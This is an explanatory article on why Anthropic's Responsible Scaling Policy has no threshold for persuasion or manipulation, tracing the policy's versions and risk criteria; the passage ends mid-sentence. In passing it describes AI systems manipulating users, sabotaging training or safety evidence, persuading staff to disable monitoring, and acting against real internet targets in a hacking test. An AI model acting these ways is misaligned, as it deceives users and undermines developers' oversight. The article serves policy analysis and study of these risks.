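# Why persuasion and manipulation stayed outside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy thresholds

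## What a capability threshold is, and what persuasion and manipulation mean

Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude large language models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the RSP as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks from AI systems. The policy centers on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic had issued nine versions of the RSP by July 2026, and none of them set a threshold for persuasion or manipulation.

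Anthropic regards both persuasion and manipulation as risks. It has measured how persuasive its models are, it forbids customers from running influence operations (coordinated and usually disguised efforts to shift public opinion), and it lists harmful manipulation in a separate document on its legal duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is deliberately limited to "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society.

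### How a capability threshold works

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, fixed in advance, that signals when existing safeguards would leave a meaningfully higher level of risk and the company needs to upgrade them. Fixing the level in advance matters because the company then commits itself before it has a finished product to sell.

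The biological weapons threshold in that version also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The threshold measures uplift, which is how much more harm someone can do with the model than without it, so an answer that person could find in a library would hardly count. Anthropic said it singled out this ability because it could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and because there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

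Version 2.2 required full testing for any model that was notably more capable than the last one fully tested. Anthropic defined that as a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power behind a model with improvements in algorithms, or as six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Testers first had to map the threat models, which are specific accounts of who might cause the harm, by which steps and with what help from AI. They then ran experiments on versions of the model without its safety training, because training a model to refuse requests can hide what it is able to do. They also had to allow for what a realistic attacker might add, such as expert prompting, and to forecast how soon the results might change. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well short of the threshold, it had to act as though the model had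 crossed it.

AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of safeguards, each stricter than the one below. One part of each set covers misuse of a model, and another covers theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that make it run. When version 2.2 appeared, ASL-2 was the baseline for all of Anthropic's models, and the biological weapons threshold called for ASL-3. To meet that standard, Anthropic had to build several layers of defence and have people attack them to show that a realistic adversary was highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. If it could not do this at once, it could use interim measures of equal strength. Failing that, it committed to replacing the model with a weaker one. If the shortfall was in security, it committed to deleting the weights and pausing the training of comparable models.

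Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, loosened the link between a threshold and a release. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally, arguing that a company pausing alone might let less careful rivals set the pace. It promises outright delay only in certain scenarios, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing whether its models have crossed a threshold and whether their benefits justify the remaining risk. Version 3 keeps the biological threshold in two forms. One still concerns people with basic technical training. The other concerns novel weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and a model reaches it when it can replace the world-leading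 specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

These definitions are less exact than they may sound. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that it reworded thresholds twice in the spring of 2026, once after readers pointed out an ambiguity. A threshold can therefore exist before anyone has a precise test for it, which matters for any argument that persuasion is too hard to measure.

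### How a usage policy differs

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), whose current text took effect on 12 November, sets rules for everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, from a person chatting in the Claude app to a business that builds its own service on the model. It forbids conduct such as running networks of fake accounts or offering a product that uses "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. Anthropic monitors for violations and can warn users, limit their access or close their accounts.

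None of this depends on how capable the model is, so a fabricated news site breaks the rules whichever Claude model wrote it. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), every case of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable lines. Precautions reserved for the most capable models would have missed every case. Anthropic notes that it had put extra safeguards against cyber misuse on Mythos, so the pattern does not mean that stronger models attract less abuse.

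The threshold overlaps with Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which also prohibits work on biological weapons, at every level of model ability. The threshold adds a standard of proof for enforcement. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, once a model can help a novice make such a weapon, a developer should make a "strong argument" that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects that argument to include evidence that people cannot reliably get around the restrictions. It also expects precautions against theft, because someone who has stolen the weights can use the model without an account that Anthropic could close.

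Anthropic bans influence operations but has no capability threshold for them. The RSP sets no standard for how hard the ban must be to evade, and no level of persuasive skill at which Anthropic would owe the public a further argument before going ahead. The ban is also easier to adjust than the RSP. Anthropic may tailor its usage restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate, whereas changes to the RSP need board approval.

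### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Researchers don't all define persuasion and manipulation the same way, but a Google DeepMind team's definitions suit this subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. In rational persuasion, the fair kind, the persuader is open about the goal, offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, is a type of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it works by forcibly restricting a person's options.

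The line is hard to draw in practice because it often depends on facts outside the text of the message. Suppose a town is about to vote on a new road, and a residents' association posts this under its own name: "The road will bring 4,000 lorries a day past the primary school. Vote no." The figure is correct, and readers can weigh it against what they know of the association. Now suppose a developer who owns land on a rival route posts the same words from 200 invented accounts, posing as local parents. The words are still true, but readers now mistake one company's interest for the independent opinion of 200 neighbours, and reasonably give it more weight than they would give the developer's.

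The developer has broken Anthropic's rule against misleading people about where a message comes from or how widely people hold a view, while the association has broken no rule. If both had asked Claude to draft the post, it would have done the same work for each, and a test of how well Claude writes such posts would not distinguish the two uses. This is a problem for a capability threshold, which depends on the model's skill. It is less of one for a usage policy, which covers what people do with the model, although Anthropic still has to find out who is behind the accounts.

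The line between persuasion and manipulation is no clearer within a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal, such as steering a participant towards one side of a policy question, and compared two sets of instructions. One told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, and the other omitted the tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A model following the second set may state only accurate facts and still conceal its goal, which fails the openness requirement in the team's own definition of rational persuasion. One-sidedness alone does not settle whether a model is manipulating someone. The comparison group, who read information cards and never spoke to a model, also saw arguments selected to favour one side, as readers of a campaign leaflet do.

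For this reason the team measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics. Efficacy is how far people change their beliefs or behaviour afterwards, and Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive" efficacy because fair arguments and unfair tactics may both have contributed to the change. The two measures did not consistently rise and fall together. They also correspond to different harms. An attempt at manipulation wrongs its target even if it fails, but it harms the target's interests only if it succeeds and the new belief or action is a bad one. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Anyone drafting a threshold for manipulation would have to decide whether to measure propensity or efficacy, because a model could look safe on one and dangerous on the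 other.

### Who manipulates whom

Discussions of AI manipulation often fail to distinguish three situations that call for different safeguards. In the most familiar one, people intend to manipulate others and use a model as a tool. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The RSP has no threshold for this use, which Anthropic handles through its Usage Policy.

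A model may also manipulate its own users by flattering, frightening or misleading them. It may do so because a business has instructed it to, which the Usage Policy forbids, or because its training has left it with the tendency. The RSP mentions this tendency only in passing. Version 3.4 lists evidence a developer might offer that its AI systems will not commit sabotage, including evidence that they lack "the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". The list is meant to guard against a later global catastrophe. If a chatbot talked lonely customers into expensive subscriptions, that would suggest it had this propensity, but the harm to the customers would not itself cross any threshold.

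The RSP deals directly with a model that manipulates the company running it. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where "misaligned" roughly means pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. The near-term worry is that a model used heavily inside an AI company could interfere in the training of its successors and distort the evidence about their safety. In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the threat as a model that could "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" an organisation's systems or decision-making. Anthropic explicitly limited an earlier assessment, of Claude Opus 4.6, to harm caused largely by the model's own actions and set aside threats that involve deliberate wrongdoing by people. That scope excludes influence operations, however good the model is at writing propaganda.

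Misalignment remains one of the main subjects of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists the report's threat models as misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4 of the RSP uses "manipulate" and related words several times, mostly to mean tampering with tests, training or evidence, which a model could do without changing anyone's mind. Persuasion in the ordinary sense does come within the RSP when the target is the developer's own staff and the danger is a loss of control over AI. For example, a model that talked an engineer into switching off a monitoring system would clearly fall under the misalignment threshold.

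Anthropic may have set no threshold for a model's ability to sway everyone else because it judged that mass persuasion, however harmful, falls short of a catastrophe as the RSP uses the word. Or it may have thought a catastrophe possible but the ability too poorly understood to measure, a reason it gave in a footnote to version 2.2. It may also believe that bans, monitoring and legal compliance suit the problem better than a trigger tied to what a model can do. The company has published only fragments of its reasoning, and more than one of these explanations could be true. Good experiments could solve the measurement problem within a few years, but no experiment on persuasive skill would show that a threshold is the right tool.

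## What each version of the policy has said about persuasion

Anthropic has explained why persuasion has no threshold only once in the Responsible Scaling Policy itself, in a two-sentence footnote that it removed when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In 2023, it defined catastrophe in a way that excluded most manipulation without mentioning it. Anthropic has since loosened the definition.

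| Version | In force from | What had a threshold | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse; autonomous replication | Not listed; misinformation left to other work |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research and development | Probably the footnote |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | Two levels for each of the same two areas, with cyber operations under "ongoing assessment" | The footnote |
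| 3.0 | February 2026 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research and development | Not listed |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | The same four, partly reworded | Not listed |

### The first definition of catastrophe

In version 1.0, Anthropic limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, meaning "large-scale devastation" such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI model also had to cause the devastation directly, and it had to be devastation that would not have happened without the model. Manipulation could be harmful enough to qualify, but it fits these two causal requirements poorly.

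A group could use a model to write thousands of fake eyewitness accounts of queues outside several large banks. If depositors believed the accounts and withdrew their savings, sound banks could fail, and the losses could plausibly reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Other harms that people associate with manipulation are harder to count. If half a country stopped trusting its election results, there might be no deaths and no measurable financial loss. Anthropic's figures were only examples, so they did not strictly rule out such a harm, but the word "devastation" suggests something more tangible.

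Directness is the bigger obstacle. In the bank example, the model only writes messages, and the depositors do the damage by withdrawing their money, each for reasons that seem sensible at the time. Anthropic cannot have meant to exclude every case where a human choice comes between the model and the harm, because a biological weapon, the first kind of misuse it planned to test for, also needs a person who decides to build and release it. The difference is probably that a released pathogen infects people whatever they believe, whereas a rumour causes harm only if people act on it, and a journalist, a regulator or a sceptical relative may intervene first.

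In a footnote to the definition, Anthropic said more explicitly that it meant direct damage and not "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", which it called important but outside the document's scope. A slow campaign to shift opinion before an election is clearly such a process, but it is less clear whether the bank run is.

The requirement that the harm would not have occurred without the model is hard to apply to persuasion. People spread propaganda and started bank runs long before language models existed, so anyone blaming a model would have to show that the same campaign would have failed with human writers. Anthropic's test for dangerous misuse also measured how much a model added beyond search engines and textbooks. That comparison works fairly well for weapons, because an expert can check whether a textbook contains the missing step. For propaganda, the natural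 comparison is with an office of paid writers, and a model may only do the same work more cheaply and in more languages. Anthropic did, however, count lower cost as one of the ways a model could raise the risk of a catastrophe.

The definition therefore did more to exclude manipulation than the thresholds did. Version 1.0 had a general threshold for catastrophic misuse, with weapons and cyber threats as examples. Another threshold covered early signs that a model could replicate itself without human help, which Anthropic would infer from a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. A manipulation campaign that directly caused devastation would have fallen under the misuse threshold. Anthropic does not seem to have had such a campaign in mind, because the policy's introduction grouped misinformation with bias and toxicity as harms the company was addressing in other work.

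### The persuasion footnote

In version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic replaced the general misuse threshold with thresholds for specific abilities. Anthropic recorded in its changelog that it had added one for AI research and development. It also reduced autonomous replication to a "checkpoint", a level at which it would do more testing but not automatically strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for the stricter safeguards.

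Once Anthropic was listing abilities by name, it had more need to explain leaving one out. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it recognised the "potential risks of highly persuasive AI models" and was "actively consulting experts", but believed the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". Version 2.1 has the same wording. The footnote probably goes back to version 2.0, since none of the changes Anthropic listed between 2.0 and 2.1 concerned persuasion.

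The footnote links to Anthropic's own 2024 experiment on how persuasive its models were. Anthropic still regarded the ability as poorly understood after this experiment, since a researcher can measure how far an argument shifts opinion without knowing how large a shift would be dangerous. The footnote is attached to a paragraph on how Anthropic chose its priorities. The company drew on commissioned research, specialists, forecasters, published work, talks with other companies and internal discussion, but it did not say what any of these sources had told it about persuasion.

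Version 2.2 also listed capabilities that could pose serious risks and might need stronger safeguards, but for which Anthropic could not yet specify the threshold or the safeguards. The only entry was cyber operations, which covered the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive attacks. Anthropic promised to test models for this ability, before or after release, and to publish notable results. It hoped to do so about every six months. It would also consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber skills or releasing them in stages. It aimed to decide on the threshold and safeguards in a later version.

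Anthropic reported only that it was consulting experts on persuasion. It did not promise tests, published results or a later decision. It left persuasion out because it did not understand the ability well enough. But it created the list for a similar reason, so lack of understanding cannot fully explain the difference.

Anthropic may have found the cyber risk easier to describe. The cyber entry mentioned previously unknown software flaws, complex malware and break-ins that are hard to detect, and a tester can check whether a model has produced any of these. An equally concrete list for persuasion would be hard to write, since a dangerous message may look much like a harmless one. Or Anthropic may have judged the cyber threat to be greater. Its wording slightly supports this second explanation, since it used "serious risks" for the listed capabilities and "potential risks" for persuasion,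 but the choice of adjectives is weak evidence.

In version 2.1, Anthropic introduced a commitment to re-examine all its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards. It made such a move in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 protections for some of its models. The next version of the policy, published nine months later, had no threshold for persuasion and no footnote about it.

### The February 2026 rewrite

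Anthropic removed the footnote in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It also dropped the "ongoing assessment" list, so cyber operations lost their formal entry too. The weapons thresholds no longer mentioned radiological or nuclear weapons. The four remaining thresholds covered known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems with the opportunity to commit high-stakes sabotage, and automated research and development.

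Anthropic gave no reason for removing the footnote. Its changelog describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement for the reasoning, but the announcement mentions neither persuasion nor the removed cyber entry. Anthropic may have decided that persuasion was no longer a concern. It may also have dropped the footnote only because it removed the surrounding paragraph, which explained how it chose its priorities. Anthropic now gives its criteria for choosing threats in its Risk Reports.

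Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite have some bearing on persuasion. It had found fixed capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. It took precautions anyway, but thought its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for action by governments and other companies.

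A persuasion threshold would probably be even harder to test than the biological ones, because experiments on people are slow and researchers would have to connect a change in someone's survey answers to a harm to society. But Anthropic kept its biological thresholds even though the test results were ambiguous, so it evidently did not consider uncertain tests a sufficient reason to leave a risk out.

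The rewrite also weakened the footnote's argument. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell short. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an account of the changes by the AI policy research centre GovAI, dates that commitment to version 1.0. The commitment gave Anthropic good reason to hesitate before adding a poorly understood ability, since a badly drawn threshold could have stopped a release unnecessarily or let a dangerous model through.

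Version 3 carries less of that risk, because Anthropic could have recommended that developers make a strong argument about mass manipulation without promising to meet that standard unilaterally. A new threshold would still have added work, since Anthropic has to assess every listed threat in its Risk Reports. Anthropic also says it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most. That is a reason to keep the list short, but it does not explain why persuasion in particular should be left out.

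### Whether the new definition admits mass manipulation

Anthropic adopted its current definition in version 3.0. It covers only the most severe harms but includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems" among them. Anthropic also removed the figures for deaths and damage, the requirement that a model cause the harm directly, and the footnote that set aside indirect effects on society.

On its face, this covers mass manipulation more easily. A collapse of trust in elections across many countries could count as destabilising global systems even if nobody died and nobody could estimate the damage in money. Nobody would have to prove that the harm would have been impossible without AI, either.

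The new standard does, however, look higher than the old one in severity. An attack that killed 2,000 people would have met the 2023 definition, but it might not rank among the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause. In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons required damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By version 3.4, Anthropic had lowered this to damage comparable to the pandemic's or worse, which is still a very high bar. A foreign government that used AI to swing one national election would do serious harm, but probably not enough to meet that bar. The bank run would have to spread well beyond one country to meet it. A campaign that went on for years and left the public in many democracies unable to agree on basic facts is a better candidate, though it would be hard to say when it became a catastrophe.

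Anthropic has also stopped requiring that the risks it assesses lead directly to catastrophe. Its sabotage threshold covers actions that make a later global catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic reasoned that if AI sabotage made a transformative catastrophe 1.5 times as likely, the expected harm from the sabotage would be about half that of the original risk. Anthropic did not apply this arithmetic to manipulation that made a war or a seizure of power more likely, though someone could if they were able to estimate the increase.

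One pathway to sabotage in that report is "decision sabotage within major governments", in which a model distorts the decisions of officials who rely on it. The report also covers the possibility that people who control highly capable AI could use faster research to upset the balance of power within or between countries. Both are broad political harms that depend on what institutions do next, the kind of harm the 2023 footnote had placed out of scope. The policy can therefore cover an AI system that manipulates a government from the inside, but it has no threshold for a government's use of AI to manipulate its public.

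Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any particular law defines it, such as California's SB 53, an AI transparency statute. It deals with those laws in separate documents. The new definition's looser wording may owe more to this separation than to any view about which harms matter, so it should not be read as a change of mind about manipulation. A risk can also meet the definition without being given a threshold. In the February report, Anthropic assessed only "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", so it can accept that mass manipulation might be catastrophic and still leave it out of the assessment.

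### Revisions since the rewrite

Anthropic has revised version 3 four times without restoring the footnote or adding a threshold for persuasion. It explained each revision, sometimes in detail. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its research threshold, said it might pause development even where the policy did not require it, and gave the trust that helps oversee the company more say over outside review of Risk Reports. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4, in July, changed the research threshold again and required Anthropic to disclose, in general terms, when it removes material from a public Risk Report.

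Version 3.4 of the policy appears to be the latest. Anthropic has since changed its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion document of public goals. One goal was to build an internal system for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays for finding them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The 2025 footnote had set no comparable target for persuasion, so outsiders had no benchmark for checking Anthropic's progress in understanding it.

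The research threshold is a useful comparison because Anthropic has had great trouble defining it. Anthropic admitted in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that was plausibly caused by AI.

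*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic then stated in a financial filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and had called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are consistent, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

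Anthropic was thus willing to keep a threshold for automated research that it had repeatedly struggled to define, and to declare it met based on a forecast. In 2025 it had declined to make even a provisional commitment on persuasion because it did not understand the ability well enough. The most likely explanation is that it expected much worse consequences from automated research, and so accepted much weaker evidence before committing itself.

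## How Anthropic chooses which catastrophic risks to prioritise

Anthropic's fullest account of how it picks risks is "Threat model criteria", an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic favours threats that could do great damage and are fairly likely to, that AI clearly makes worse, and that seem plausible given history. It also weighs a few practical points, such as whether anyone would get early warning. Anthropic does not apply these criteria to persuasion in the appendix, and it does not appear to have done so in any other public document.

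Any account of how Anthropic would score persuasion is therefore an inference. The best evidence is how it treated two other risks. It made biological weapons a priority and explained why. It left both cyberattacks and persuasion off the list, but later restricted some of its most capable models because of the risk of cyberattacks.

### The criteria

Anthropic looks first for a combination of "high potential damages and high likelihood". In a footnote it connects this with expected damage, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, added up over all the possible harms:

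Expected damage = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + … + (pₙ × hₙ)

Risks can be ranked by expected damage, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size. Suppose that in a given year a kind of misuse has a 2% chance of doing $50 billion of damage and a 0.1% chance of doing $16 trillion, which is one estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States. The likelier outcome adds $1 billion to the expected damage, and the rarer one adds $16 billion. The worst outcomes can therefore dominate the ranking even when they are very unlikely. The ranking also depends heavily on guesswork. If the true chance of the worst outcome were 0.01%, it would add only $1.6 billion, and nobody could tell the two probabilities apart by waiting to see what happens.

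Anthropic says it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. For automated research and development, one of its four priorities in February, it said it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. It prioritised the threat anyway because it thought a lasting shift in the global balance of power was at least plausible and the stakes could be several times higher than for any other threat on the list.

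Anthropic also asks whether AI clearly adds to the risk already posed by other technologies and background conditions. This helps to explain why it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds in February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that knowledge can greatly speed up work on chemical and biological weapons, whereas the main obstacle to radiological and nuclear weapons is access to materials, which a language model can't supply.

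Anthropic also gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. That exception is wide, because most people who worry about a new AI risk believe that AI will change the pattern. Anthropic does not say how specific the reasons have to be.

Anthropic also considers whether work on one threat would prepare it for others, which was one reason it gave for prioritising sabotage by AI systems. It considers how hard it would be to spot a threat early and respond, since prevention matters more when there is little warning. Anthropic attaches no weights or minimum scores to any of its criteria, so careful people could apply them and choose different priorities.

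### How biological weapons met the criteria

Biological weapons rank highest on potential damage. Anthropic points out that pathogens have caused some of the worst catastrophes in history, and cites several estimates that COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars.

Chemical and biological weapons do worse on historical likelihood. Anthropic acknowledges that terrorists have rarely used them and that the attacks so far have caused limited casualties. On that record alone, the threat would deserve a lower priority, but Anthropic relies on the exception for cases where AI may change the pattern. It argues that a sufficiently capable model could go well beyond what is on the public internet and raise novices to the level of experts. If such attacks have been rare because few people had the skill to carry them out, AI could make them more common than the historical record suggests.

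In one Anthropic trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. That is about 2.5 times as high, just short of Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stricter safeguards. Every plan contained critical failures. The trial is good evidence that the model helps with planning, but it provides little evidence about how many people would attempt an attack or whether a better plan on paper would lead to a working weapon.

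Anthropic acknowledged great uncertainty but concluded that even a "relatively modest (but nontrivial)" increase in the risk of such an attack should be a high priority, because the possible damage was so large. It added that an attack might come with few early warning signs and that robust defences are hard to build. It left open how much of the damage to attribute to AI, since that depends on what the attackers would have done without it.

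The same reasoning led Anthropic to rank chemical weapons below biological ones. It expects an attacker would need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. Influence campaigns would probably rank lower for the same reason, since they also build up from many small acts.

Anthropic had thus identified a plausible route to enormous harm, and it had a measured effect on one step of that route and advice from specialists. It said it had consulted Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, among others, and mentioned a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It had named no experts in its 2025 footnote on persuasion.

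### The case for a short list

Anthropic says it studies a very wide range of risks. Examples in the appendix include political bias, encouraging users' delusions, effects on jobs, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear). Several of these are close to manipulation. But Anthropic believes that giving a few risks extra focus in the RSP will produce more robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. It also expects the resulting safeguards and analyses to be partly useful against other risks.

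Some evidence supports that expectation. Anthropic first built its blocking classifiers, automated filters that stop dangerous requests or answers, to prevent help with biological weapons. It now uses such filters against cyberattacks too. It is also moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because people planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon may spread the work over many requests that look harmless individually. Influence operations can be spread out in the same way, so Anthropic might catch more of them with a system designed for other threats.

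A company that concentrates on a few risks can still handle them badly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a serious lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers blocked nothing in the traffic from outside contractors who gave feedback on the models. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

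If Anthropic could overlook such a large gap in its defences against a top-priority risk, a longer list might have left it with even less attention for each one. But the lapse could also support a longer list, because the public learned of it from a Risk Report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each report to cover noteworthy cases in which the company departed from the safeguards described in the previous one. A similar failure in its monitoring for influence operations would not obviously fall under that requirement. Outsiders are therefore likely to learn less about a risk that is left off the list, even if the company's internal work on it is just as good.

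Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who publishes as thezvi, reviewed the policy and the February report in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Mowshowitz listed cybersecurity and persuasion among the missing subjects, and called persuasion "a real issue" that other companies' frameworks had covered. As a simple remedy, Mowshowitz proposed that future reports include a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which Anthropic would explain each omission, in some cases with just a sentence or two.

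Anthropic could keep its list short and still explain why a risk is missing, because an explanation takes far less work than a full assessment. It had already done something similar for radiological and nuclear weapons in a footnote of a few lines. It could have added a comparable note on persuasion, stating which criterion persuasion failed. Readers could then have disputed the reason or watched for evidence that would change it.

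### Cyberattacks, the other omission

The same rewrite of the RSP that removed the footnote on persuasion also removed cyberattacks from the risks the policy formally covers. In the appendix, Anthropic mentions them only as a subject of its threat intelligence work, which tracks how people misuse its models, and it gives no reason there for leaving them out. Its closest thing to an explanation is a remark in the chapter on biological weapons that defenders can build robust protection against cyberattacks in a way they cannot against pathogens.

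In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the August report, Mowshowitz found it "odd, even now" to exclude cyber risks from the core threats. Mowshowitz took the reasoning to be that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, and understood that argument, but still thought Anthropic needed to deal with cyber risks in practice.

Anthropic had largely dealt with the risk of AI-assisted hacking, but outside its thresholds. According to ai.rud.is, tests before release showed that Anthropic's Mythos models were much better at offensive hacking than earlier ones. Anthropic published the evidence and held the technology back from general release while it prepared safeguards. It also started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, and gave the participants access to Mythos. In June, it released the next version in two forms that shared the same underlying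 model. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer blocks and remained invitation-only.

These measures are stronger than those Anthropic had listed for novel chemical and biological weapons, one of its official priorities. In February, the only current mitigation it listed for these weapons was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities, although its filters for known weapons would probably have caught some of the same requests. The lack of a threshold is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic is neglecting a risk.

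A threshold for hacking ability would still have given outsiders a standard for checking Anthropic's decisions. The RSP contains no such standard, so Anthropic itself decided when hacking ability had become dangerous enough to justify holding a model back, and it can also decide when the danger has passed. A company under more commercial pressure, or with different leaders, could make the opposite choice without breaking the policy.

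In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require large developers to test their models for four catastrophic risks and publish the results. The four risks were biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development. Anthropic chose them because the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier AI could plausibly enable it in the near term.

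Cyberattacks are on that list, so their absence from the RSP does not mean that Anthropic considers them less than catastrophic. Persuasion is on neither list. Anthropic drew up the two lists for different purposes, and in June it was free to name risks that its own policy left out. Persuasion's absence from both makes it less likely that the RSP omitted it by oversight, and more likely that Anthropic judged it less severe, easier to reverse or further off. It is not known which of these judgements, if any, Anthropic made.

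Hacking ability is also easier to test than persuasion, so a sharp rise in successful break-ins during testing gives a company an obvious reason to delay a release. Anthropic does not appear to have held back any model for being too persuasive. That could mean none was dangerous enough, or that no test would have made the danger as obvious.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires every Risk Report to state the criteria Anthropic used to choose its threats. The LessWrong commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* and ai.rud.is mention no change to those criteria, but both concentrate on the findings, so they could have left out a revision. Anthropic kept much the same list of threats and added neither cyberattacks nor persuasion. Readers count three or four threats, depending on whether they treat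 known and novel weapons as one.

Cyberattacks nevertheless affected the results. In late July the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using several models with internet access and some of their normal safeguards removed. According to ai.rud.is, models acted against real targets on the internet in ten of those runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Mainly because of this episode, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* also attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. A risk with no threshold of its own can thus be counted under another threat if the model acts on its own initiative.

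Anthropic also broke down the expected harm from misalignment in more detail than it had in the February appendix. It distinguished misalignment it already knows about from two unknown kinds, one that appears across many situations and one that appears only in particular circumstances. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, it treated the risk from each kind as a product of three factors:

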